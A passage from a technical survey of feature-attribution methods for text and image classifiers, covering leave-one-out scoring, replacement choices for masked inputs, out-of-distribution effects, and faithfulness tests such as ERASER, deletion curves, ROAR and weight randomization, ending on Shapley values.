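conditional: Σ *p*(*v* | *x*₋ᵢ) *f*(*v*, *x*₋ᵢ).

Suppose a 22-year-old applicant has worked for two years. A marginal draw might give her 35 years of work experience, while a conditional draw would give her between zero and about six. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal draws by default because conditional draws change the question, although marginal draws can force a model to extrapolate to impossible combinations of features.

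Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional draws are consistent with the axioms of probability. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of a class given all the features, the conditional average is the probability of that class given the remaining features. This argument is good if we want the best prediction from incomplete information, but less persuasive if we want to know what a particular model uses. In the earlier example of two identical columns, where the model uses only the first, a conditional draw for the first column always restores its original value. That column's leave-one-out score is therefore zero, even though the column completely determines the output.

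The replacement also affects which features count as sufficient. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three tests of whether a set of features is enough to keep a prediction the same. The other features can take one fixed value, random values, or the worst values within some range. For handwritten digits, an existing method called Anchors selected about 9% of the pixels as sufficient. With those pixels unchanged, the prediction stayed the same in 91% of images when the other pixels were random, but in only 16% when they were black.

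The worst-case test was the easiest to pass, at 98%, because it allowed only small changes to each pixel and so left the rest of the digit visible. Its guarantee covers only changes of that size. For film reviews, Bassan and colleagues trained networks to mark a sufficient set of words alongside each prediction. These sets averaged 29% of the words when the other words were replaced with mask tokens and 50% when they were replaced with random words.

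### The out-of-distribution objection

Masking is meant to show the effect of removing information, but the output may change only because the masked input is unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, illustrate this with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 in base-2 log-odds. The comma would get a substantial score, although it carries no information about the film.

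The effect can also favor one class. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches while leaving the tumor visible changed the prediction to "healthy". Under a necessity test, those patches would wrongly count as necessary as a group. The bias tends to get worse as more of the input is masked, so it should be a bigger problem for leave-one-in, which masks everything but one feature, than for leave-one-out.

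*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why a model's outputs on masked inputs are hard to interpret. Ordinary training gives the model no feedback on these inputs, so its predictions for them depend partly on arbitrary factors such as its random initial weights. Two classifiers could agree on every real sentence and still produce different explanations. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so Hase and colleagues call these explanations "socially misaligned".

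Their remedy is to train the classifier on masked inputs too, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. Bassan and colleagues object that masking words at random may hide the ones that matter, and that it is unclear how many to mask. A more basic limitation is that retraining produces a different classifier. Retraining is sensible before deployment, but it can't explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial service.

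Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and correct its outputs. They fit a linear adjustment to the raw class scores so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the corresponding complete inputs. The adjustment takes little compute, and it improved LIME's and SHAP's explanations of brain scans on a test of sufficiency. But it is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when masking has removed the evidence for it, so the target is still "tumor" when black patches cover the tumor. The adjustment is too simple to restore the right answer for each scan, but it could make necessary features look less necessary than they are.

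A third approach is to choose less disruptive replacements, but these may fail to remove the information. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared replacements for image pixels, including black, average colors, noise, shuffled pixels and realistic content from an image generator. It measured how much each one reduced the network's class scores and how far it moved the image from real images in the network's internal representation. The replacements that removed more information also moved the images further from real ones, and none did well on both measures. Most images made entirely of replacement pixels still got a confident prediction, so the replacements were not neutral. The best compromise was an image computed for each network to leave its last internal layer at zero, but computing it requires access to the network's internals.

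Researchers disagree about whether to replace removed words with the mask token. Kim and colleagues rejected it because it doesn't appear in the data used to train classifiers on their task. Bassan and colleagues consider it a natural choice for BERT, which was pretrained on general text containing it. *DocXEval* (2026) provides some evidence for the second view. In that study, randomly replacing 10% to 80% of a document's features affected a document-reading model less when the mask token replaced the words than when other fixed values did. A small effect can mean that a replacement preserves information about what was removed, but the mask token is the same for every word, so it can reveal only that a word was there.

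### Nonsense that keeps the prediction

Odd inputs can also leave a prediction unchanged when it should change. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed this with input reduction, which removes the least important word, rescores the rest, and repeats while the prediction stays the same. The words left should be the ones that matter most.

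In one example, a network had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. Input reduction shortened the question to "did". The network still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Feng and colleagues tested three tasks, with networks typical of the time:

| Task | Average words left | Human score, full text | Human score, reduced text |
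|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a paragraph | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| Answer a question about a photograph | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |
| Decide whether one sentence contradicts another (contradictions only) | 1.5 (all classes) | 76 | 61 |

The networks gave the same answers to the reduced texts as to the full ones. Crowd workers did much worse on the reduced texts and had little or no preference between them and random word selections of the same length.

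The word "did" counts as sufficient for the answer about Tesla if the test blanks out every other word in the question. But the paragraph stayed in place, and the network might have picked the same phrase from it with no question at all. The result also depends on using blanks. If the test replaced the other words with realistic alternatives, "did" would no longer look sufficient. For example, "How much did Astor invest?" also contains "did", but a competent network would answer it with a sum of money.

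Feng and colleagues blame the networks more than the test, because the networks had never been trained to give uncertain predictions on nonsense. They trained the networks further to spread probability evenly across the possible answers when given reduced texts. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, but input reduction stopped earlier, leaving 5.0 words on average for questions about paragraphs. The Tesla question became "spend Astor money on ?".

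Random initial weights can't fully explain these results. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences from the third task to a network with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original network for 81% of them. The two networks had probably learned some of the same shortcuts from the data, such as words that occur mostly in one class. Some reduced sentences that look like nonsense to people may therefore show what a classifier uses.

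### Averaging over plausible words

Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid broken sentences altogether. Their method, input marginalization, is a conditional draw for text:

1. Mask word *i* and have BERT estimate the probability *p*(*v* | *x*₋ᵢ) of every word *v* in its vocabulary.
2. Put each sufficiently likely word in the gap and run the classifier.
3. Average the outputs, weighted by the words' probabilities: *m* = Σ *p*(*v* | *x*₋ᵢ) *f*(*x*₋ᵢ, *v*).
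4. Take the score log-odds(*f*(*x*)) − log-odds(*m*).

BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues used only words with a probability above 0.00001 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. In the sentence about great fun, the candidates to replace the second comma include "a", which leaves the classifier's output at 0.977, and "not", which lowers it to 0.457. But "not" has a probability of only 0.002, so it has little influence on the average.

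This method compares a word with its alternatives, which deletion cannot do, so it can also give the word a different role. In a negative review that calls a film a "bit" disappointing, "bit" got a negative score because the alternatives include stronger words like "very".

In 500 film reviews, words that human annotators had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053 with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding tokens. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence that input marginalization gives more accurate scores. But input marginalization can also shrink the scores of important words, and this measure doesn't account for that because it covers only neutral words.

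### When the replacement is the original word

Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". The classifier has to decide how this relates to a second sentence, "A group of people prepare cars for racing", and the correct answer is that they contradict each other. If we mask "hot", BERT restores it with a probability of 0.9997. The probability is 0.9877 for "air" and 0.9628 for "balloons".

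Suppose the classifier gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95. Even if every other word in place of "hot" lowered this to zero, the average would still be 0.9997 × 0.95, or about 0.9497. In general, if BERT restores the original word with probability *p*, the drop in probability is

(1 − *p*) × (*f*(*x*) − average output with the other words),

which can't exceed 1 − *p*. For "hot", the limit is 0.0003. The score is low because the word is predictable, whatever the classifier does with it. When Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's final layer with random numbers, three times over, the scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero.

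Log-odds allow a partial exception. If the classifier's probability were 0.9999 with "hot" and fell to zero with any other word, the score for "hot" would be about 2, using base-2 logarithms. If the probability with "hot" were 0.95 instead, the score would be at most 0.01.

The problem is common. Across three datasets, BERT's first guess was the original word 49%, 60% and 65% of the time, and the average probability of these correct guesses was at least 0.81. So for a typical correctly guessed word, the drop in probability can't exceed about 0.19. A better language model would make it worse, because it would restore the original word more often. (Pham and colleagues also compared input marginalization directly with deletion, and found no evidence that it was better.)

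Pham and colleagues decide against excluding the original word and averaging over the rest, because the other candidates for "hot" have almost no probability and using them would bring back unnatural text. This is convincing for "hot", where the next candidate is "compressed", but less so for "balloons". A low probability can simply mean that another word fits much better. For example, "engines" has a probability of only 0.0019, but "hot air engines" is perfectly good English.

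### Infilling from the other class

Another solution is to ask for a replacement that belongs to a different class. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method generates 20 altered versions of each text, each with a different set of words replaced. In half of them, the language model must fill the gaps so that the text keeps its predicted class ("neutral infill"). In the other half, it must push the text towards another class ("boundary infill"). The remaining words must stay unchanged. As in ordinary LIME, a linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then provides the scores.

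Boundary infill helps because the language model can't put the original word back. Replacing "terrible" with a synonym like "poor" would be almost as bad, because the review would stay negative and "terrible" would look unimportant. Mihaila and colleagues therefore forbid synonyms for important words, so the model has to write something like "great".

This relies on several assumptions:

- The language model's idea of the other class must resemble the classifier's. If a classifier relies on an irrelevant word like "Posting", as in the newsgroup example, nothing tells the language model what to write instead.
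- A suitable replacement must exist. No single word in place of "hot" would make people who are preparing balloons prepare cars, so the whole phrase has to change.
- The experimenter must have some idea of which words matter, because boundary infill gives priority to masking words that already seem important.

Boundary infill also changes the test from whether a typical replacement would change the prediction to whether a contrary word can, a condition that is easier to meet. The hate speech experiment described earlier filled gaps with neutral text instead.

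Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, with 50 texts per task. They checked whether the scores ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important above the others. The measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so 0.5 is what chance would give:

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
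|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's internal workings, and LLiMe lets a language model paraphrase the text freely. LIME-LLM scored highest on all three tasks, though its scores are closer to chance than to a perfect score of 1.

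LIME's results look suspicious. Reversing its ranking would raise its score from 0.255 to 0.745, which is better than LIME-LLM's. Broken text alone should push a ranking's score towards 0.5, not far below it, and SHAP also removes words but stays above 0.5. LIME's scores may have been for the wrong class. That would also fit its result of 0.510 on film reviews, where half the texts were positive and half negative. The reported improvements of 34% to 135% over LIME are therefore weak evidence for fluent replacements, and the comparison with SHAP is more informative.

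Agreement with people is also a questionable target. If a classifier depends on "Posting", a correct explanation should differ from the human annotations. Mihaila and colleagues tuned their instructions to the language model partly on rationales that a Claude model wrote, which may have steered the method towards words that seem important to a reader. The choice of language model also affects the results. For the same classifier on film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash but 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

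### Removing a cue inside the network

All these replacements change the input. Experimenters with access to a network can also replace its internal values, but the result then depends on how late in the computation they do it. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed", but their experiment concerns removal partway through the computation, not masking of the input.

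They paired each image with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the water behind a bird, and kept only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the predicted class's score. They then ran the original image through the network and, one layer at a time, replaced the internal values at the cue's location with those from the copy. They measured how much of the cue's effect on the output disappeared.

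The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers, but in 86% to 93% of pairs it largely stopped working at some later layer, typically 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had spread to other locations. This held for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on images of birds and of cars.

Masking the input avoids this problem because it removes the cue before the information can spread, but how the cue is removed still matters. When Wang and Lu edited the cue out of the input to correct the classifier, the predictions still differed from those for the matched copies. The remaining difference was 36% of the original for birds and 41% for cars.

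## How can the scores be tested, and do realistic replacements improve them?

Input marginalization and LIME-LLM are both based on the idea that more natural replacements give better scores. To check this, we need a way to tell better scores from worse ones.

### Why there is seldom a right answer

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew which features mattered to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance. The models where we do know this are mostly artificial, like the threshold model with eight inputs.

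A leave-one-out score is, by definition, the effect of deleting one word, so it can't be wrong about that effect. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.50, the word's score is 0.50. It is less certain whether the scores also predict other effects, such as which words matter most when several are deleted together.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines this more precisely, requiring that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input and that the model's training covered such changes. LOO scores automatically predict the effects of single deletions, but most classifiers are not trained on texts with deleted words. Tests of faithfulness use different changes and, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), are not equivalent.

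### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common tests for text come from ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*. Let *r* be the words that an explanation selects as its rationale, and let *f* be the probability of the predicted class. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone).

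High comprehensiveness is good because removing the right words should lower the probability a lot. ERASER's sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the rationale is kept, so a low value is good. This reverses the sufficiency scores in earlier sections, where a high value meant that a feature secured the prediction. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, follows ERASER. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead counts how often the rationale alone preserves the prediction, so a high value is good.

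For the invented film review, which the classifier called positive with a probability of 0.80, one-word rationales would score as follows:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness | ERASER sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| acting | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| drags | −0.13 | 0.70 |

"Superb" does best on both measures. Its sufficiency is negative because the classifier is more confident about that word alone than about the whole review. For a single word, comprehensiveness equals the LOO score, so it adds information about LOO only when the rationale has more than one word.

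To test a ranking of words instead of a fixed rationale, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also measure how well the ranking matches passages that people marked as evidence. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, they found:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Match with human marks |
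|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

All three methods beat random rankings on both measures of faithfulness, so the words they select influence this classifier. The scores would be harder to compare between classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) used toy models to show that the best and worst possible scores depend on how the model works. For example, a classifier that needs only one of ten favorable words will stay confident until all ten are removed, so even a perfect ranking gets low comprehensiveness.

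These tests can also create out-of-distribution inputs themselves, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* notes for sufficiency.

The tests also can't rank explanations of a model that has learned nothing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and its newer relative ModernBERT on random strings of words and punctuation with random labels. The models performed at chance level, but one gradient method tended to pick tokens in particular positions, such as the start of the text, much more than the other methods did. On random strings of punctuation marks, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for all six methods, including the biased one. These scores are correct, since no token had much influence, but they don't reveal the bias.

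### Deletion curves

A deletion curve records the same kind of drop step by step. The experimenter removes the highest-ranked feature, runs the model, then removes the next feature without restoring the previous one. The curve plots the probability of the predicted class against the number of features removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve (AUC) should be small. An insertion curve starts with a blank input and adds the features in the same order, so its area should be large. For images, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) divides the process into 100 steps and fills the missing parts of the image with the dataset's average color.

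Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained ModernBERT on hospital discharge summaries to predict whether a patient with kidney stones stayed in hospital longer than the median. To draw deletion curves for 20 summaries, they ranked the words with LIME and removed the top ten one by one. The model's confidence usually dropped sharply after one or two removals and levelled off after three or four. Removing random words had a weaker, more gradual effect.

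LIME had therefore found some words that mattered. Miok and colleagues also conclude that the lower-ranked words contribute little, but the curve can't establish this. A word may matter in the full summary but have no effect once the words it interacts with have been removed. LOO would test the word with those other words still in place.

A steep curve can also mean that the removals misled the model. In an image experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing features in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients made the output fall fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs that mislead a network through small changes. Occlusion, a method related to LOO that slides a masking square across the image, did not have this problem.

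*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing deletion tests for images often distinguished poorly between real attribution maps and randomly generated ones.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to separate the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs:

1. Score the features of every training and test example.
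2. Remove the highest-scoring share, such as 10%, from each example.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.

A better ranking should lower accuracy more, because it removes more of the useful information. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting and compared the results with those from random removal.

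Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% after retraining. The drop without retraining is therefore a poor measure of how much information the pixels contained. Under ROAR, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random rankings.

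They also built a dataset where the right answer was known, with 4 informative features and 12 useless ones, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

ROAR's main limitation is that the retrained model isn't the one we wanted to explain. Suppose a newsgroup classifier relies on "Posting", but "Host" would have worked equally well. After we remove "Posting", a new classifier can learn to use "Host" and be just as accurate, so a correct explanation would look wrong. Li and colleagues' retrained networks made this kind of substitution. ROAR tests whether the removed features carry information that a similar model could not get from other features, and only indirectly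 whether the original model used them.

ROAR can also leak an image's class through the shape of the removed areas, because an explanation often selects different areas for different classes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that this shape contained almost as much information about the class as the altered images did. A related test, ROAD, is designed to reduce this leakage. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring an attribution map, or keeping only the maximum in each neighborhood, improved its ROAD score in most comparisons. Neither operation can add information about the model, so the improvement must come from the shape of the removed areas.

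### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test whether an explanation depends on the trained model at all. They replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compare the explanations before and after. They also train a second network on randomly shuffled labels and compare its explanations with the original network's.

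Randomizing the model's weights changed the plain gradient maps substantially but left the guided backpropagation maps almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model.

Failing this check is strong evidence against a method, since an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights can't reveal a fault in them. A method that assigned new random scores each time would pass, so passing is only weak evidence in a method's favor. Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed.

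### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers can also compare the selected words with those that people marked as evidence. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words in both selections divided by the number in at least one. DeYoung and colleagues say such comparisons measure plausibility, meaning how reasonable an explanation seems to people. A close match doesn't establish that the model used those words. In the film-review results above, attention matched the human marks best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

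Pham and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a classifier that predicts human labels well should rely on the words people consider important. This argument is plausible only when nothing else in the data predicts the label, which wasn't true of the newsgroup messages.

The same problem affects how we interpret odd explanations. In the discharge summaries, LIME's top words included "no", "and" and strings of underscores. Miok and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the explanations, but the classifier may have used those tokens.

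### Deletion against input marginalization

Pham and colleagues used all these kinds of test to compare plain LOO deletion with input marginalization, which averages over BERT's suggestions for the missing word. They trained BERT classifiers on three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews, averaging about 20 tokens), e-SNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other, about 24 tokens) and MultiRC (questions about a paragraph with proposed answers, about 299 tokens).

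The six tests were two deletion curves, two versions of ROAR, weight randomization and agreement with human highlights. Only the comparison with human highlights covered all three datasets. The ROAR results are for SST-2 alone, and the other tests covered SST-2 and e-SNLI.

For the deletion curves, they removed up to 20% of the tokens in two ways. One version deleted each token, and the other replaced it with BERT's most likely suggestion. The areas under the curves, where lower is better, were:

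| Dataset | Removal in the test | LOO deletion | Input marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Delete | 0.4241 | 0.4732 |
| SST-2 | Replace with BERT's word | 0.5065 | 0.4922 |
| e-SNLI | Delete | 0.2506 | 0.3912 |
| e-SNLI | Replace with BERT's word | 0.3328 | 0.2816 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way the method does. The same pattern appeared on SST-2 when a different language model, RoBERTa, supplied the replacement words. Kim and colleagues had reported that input marginalization was better, but they used only the replacement test and didn't compare against plain deletion.

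Testing LOO scores by deletion is circular, because LOO already ranks words by how much the output probability falls when each one is deleted. No method can beat LOO on the first deletion, since LOO's top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers it most.

The replacement test may also favor input marginalization because the method ranks predictable words low. When those words are removed, BERT often puts them back, so nothing changes. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion curves share this bias towards methods that remove words the same way the test does.

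ROAR is less directly circular because it trains new classifiers. Without any removal, the SST-2 classifiers were right on 92.62% of examples. After deletion and retraining, their average accuracy, where lower is better, was:

| Share of words deleted | LOO deletion | Input marginalization | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.59% | 76.22% | 89.22% |
| 20% | 68.94% | 70.07% | 87.75% |
| 30% | 67.89% | 66.54% | 85.62% |

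Both methods clearly found words that mattered, because deleting their top 10% did far more damage than deleting a random 30%. The gap between the methods at 10% was statistically significant (*p* = 0.037), but none of the other gaps was, including the three from the ROAR version that used BERT's words. Six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence that LOO is better. The results also give no evidence that input marginalization is better.

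LOO matched human highlights better overall. Its IoU on SST was 0.276, against 0.238 for input marginalization. The gap was small on e-SNLI when at least two annotators had marked a word (0.342 against 0.332) and larger when all three had (0.341 against 0.281). On MultiRC, where people had marked whole sentences, both scores were very low (0.089 against 0.044). On SST, people had also marked 51% of the words that input marginalization selected, against 48% for LOO, but input marginalization missed more of the marked words.

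In the randomization test, Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer. On SST-2, 71% of LOO scores changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalization. They treat more sign changes as better, but two unrelated sets of scores would differ in sign only about half the time, so it isn't clear that 71% is better than 62%. The size of the changes is more informative. On e-SNLI, the two methods' scores started with the same average size, but LOO's changed by 0.26 and input marginalization's by 0.16.

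### One missing word or many

Deleting a word makes a sentence less natural, so why did realistic replacements not help? Pham and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell on the altered texts, in percentage points:

| Alteration | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| Replace one token with BERT's word | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
| Delete about half the tokens, as LIME does | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

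Removing a single token did little harm, so a realistic replacement could do little to improve the result. Individual scores could still be wrong, since removing a token can distort a probability without changing the class, as with the comma in Kim and colleagues' example. The larger losses with LIME have two possible causes, because deleting half a text removes real evidence and makes the text ungrammatical.

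As an example of how a classifier responds to such fragments, Miok and colleagues wrote a short note about a patient with chest pain and used LIME to make 500 versions with random words masked. The classifier predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75 for 86 of them (17%), including some that were close to nonsense. One that scored 0.778 still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, so its score might have been reasonable. The classifier's training data also covered only patients with kidney stones, so even the complete note was unlike that data.

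Since LIME alters so many words at once, it should benefit more from realistic replacements. Pham and colleagues tested this by filling LIME's gaps with BERT's most likely words. The new version did better in all nine ROAR comparisons on SST-2, which used three ways of removing words and three shares. With plain deletion, the retrained classifiers' accuracy was:

| Share of words deleted | Ordinary LIME | LIME with BERT's words |
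|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.51% | 73.99% |
| 20% | 75.30% | 72.22% |
| 30% | 77.45% | 70.82% |

Accuracy for ordinary LIME rose when the share deleted increased from 20% to 30%. Removing more evidence shouldn't make reviews easier to classify, so these deletions may have leaked the label. If LIME deletes praise from positive reviews and criticism from negative ones, the remaining words suggest the opposite label, and a new classifier can learn to reverse them. The gap at 30% may therefore exaggerate the benefit of BERT's replacement words, though the advantage also appears at smaller shares.

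Realistic replacement words did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights. Its IoU was 0.319 in the ordinary version and 0.317 with BERT's words, and further training BERT on film reviews didn't help. So for these BERT classifiers, realistic replacements made little difference when one word was missing. When many words were missing, they improved the rankings as measured by ROAR, but not the rankings' agreement with human judgment.

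### Realistic replacements in the test itself

The choice of replacement may matter more for models not fine-tuned for the task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned one for each classification task, and the other was a general instruction-following model.

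Their test leaves the explanation methods alone and makes the removal more realistic:

1. Mask the 10% of words that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so as to push the text towards the classifier's second choice of class.
3. If the prediction doesn't change, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

A better explanation should let the editor change the prediction with fewer masked words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as out of distribution if the classifier's own language model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. On SST-2, with the instruction-following version of the model, 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens fell below this threshold, as did 20% to 81% of texts with deleted words, depending on which method had chosen the words. Between 1% and 11% of edited texts fell below it.

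For the fine-tuned version, it was below 3% with every kind of replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's general knowledge of language, so the low figure may only mean that this version is worse at recognizing broken text.

The rankings of explanation methods followed the same pattern. They were similar for the fine-tuned model whatever the replacement, but for the instruction-following model they agreed well only among the three editors. Editors are therefore a more consistent choice for such models, though three editors with the same kind of training could share the same errors.

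With one of the editors, the average share of words masked on SST-2 was:

| Explanation method | Fine-tuned | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| LOO, setting each word to zero | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| A version of SHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random | 44.6% | 44.8% |

LOO clearly beat random selection for the fine-tuned model, even though LOO's scores came from unrealistic inputs. Its advantage was smaller for the instruction-following model. When that model sorted news articles into four subjects, no method consistently beat random selection.

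### Stability is not faithfulness

The 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues also covers newer models, but it tests only whether LOO explanations remain stable under small edits. They did so far more often for the four larger language models than for BERT and RoBERTa. Each model classified 200 texts from each of three datasets, with 18 kinds and strengths of edit.

The difference also appears in the five highest-ranked words. Their overlap before and after an edit, measured as IoU, averaged about 0.61 for BERT and RoBERTa and between 0.85 and 0.89 for the larger models. Among the larger models, stability also improved with size. The top word changed in about 15% of comparisons for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and in 8% for the one with 70 billion. LOO isn't unusually unstable. In a smaller comparison on BERT, its top word changed less often than LIME's (59% against 74%).

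Zhang and colleagues checked that the gap remained when the predicted class stayed the same. This rules out changed predictions as the cause, but the classifier's very high confidence could still be responsible. A fine-tuned BERT classifier can return probabilities like 0.9996, as in one of Pham and colleagues' examples. Deleting any single word may then lower the probability only slightly, so a trivial difference can decide which word ranks first. Comparing the sizes of the drops, as well as their order, would help show how much of the instability comes from these near-ties.

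Zhang and colleagues also warn that a stable explanation can be consistently misleading. A method that always chose the first word of a text would give the same explanation after most edits, but that explanation would provide no information about the model.

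## When does testing one feature at a time mislead?

LOO keeps the rest of the input in place. If the rest contains a substitute for the masked feature, the prediction stays the same and the feature scores zero, even if the classifier relies on it. If two features work only in combination, masking either one removes the whole effect, so each gets full credit for it. A more realistic replacement for the masked feature solves neither problem.

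### Either word or both words

Imagine two classifiers that look for the words "superb" and "moving" in film reviews. The either-word classifier predicts "positive" if a review contains at least one of them. The both-words classifier predicts "positive" only if it contains both. Write 1 for a positive prediction and 0 otherwise. For a review with both words, the results are:

| | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
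|---|---|---|
| Prediction with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction with one word | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction with neither | 0 | 0 |
| LOO score of each word | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-in score of each word | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the either-word classifier, each word is sufficient, but both have an LOO score of 0, so someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that the classifier uses neither word. In the both-words classifier, each word scores 1 although neither is sufficient. These scores are correct answers to the but-for question, but they make no sense as shares of the credit because they add up to 2, while the total effect of the two words is only 1.

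The same thing happens outside text. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a two-feature investment example in which LOO credits neither feature for the performance. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team of AI agents in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent changes nothing because its clone does the same work, so every LOO score is zero.

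A classifier can behave this way without an explicit either-word rule. Suppose a logistic regression adds 4 to the log-odds for each of the two words. If the log-odds start at −2, one word raises them to 2, so either word is enough for a positive prediction. If they start at −6, one word raises them only to −2, so a positive prediction requires both. In both cases, each word's LOO and leave-one-in scores are 4 in log-odds. Scoring in log-odds therefore avoids the misleading zero but doesn't show whether one word is enough. In probability, the LOO score is 0.12 when either word is enough and 0.76 when both are required.

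### What Shapley values add

The usual remedy for redundancy is the Shapley value, the average from game theory that SHAP estimates. If there are *n* features and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

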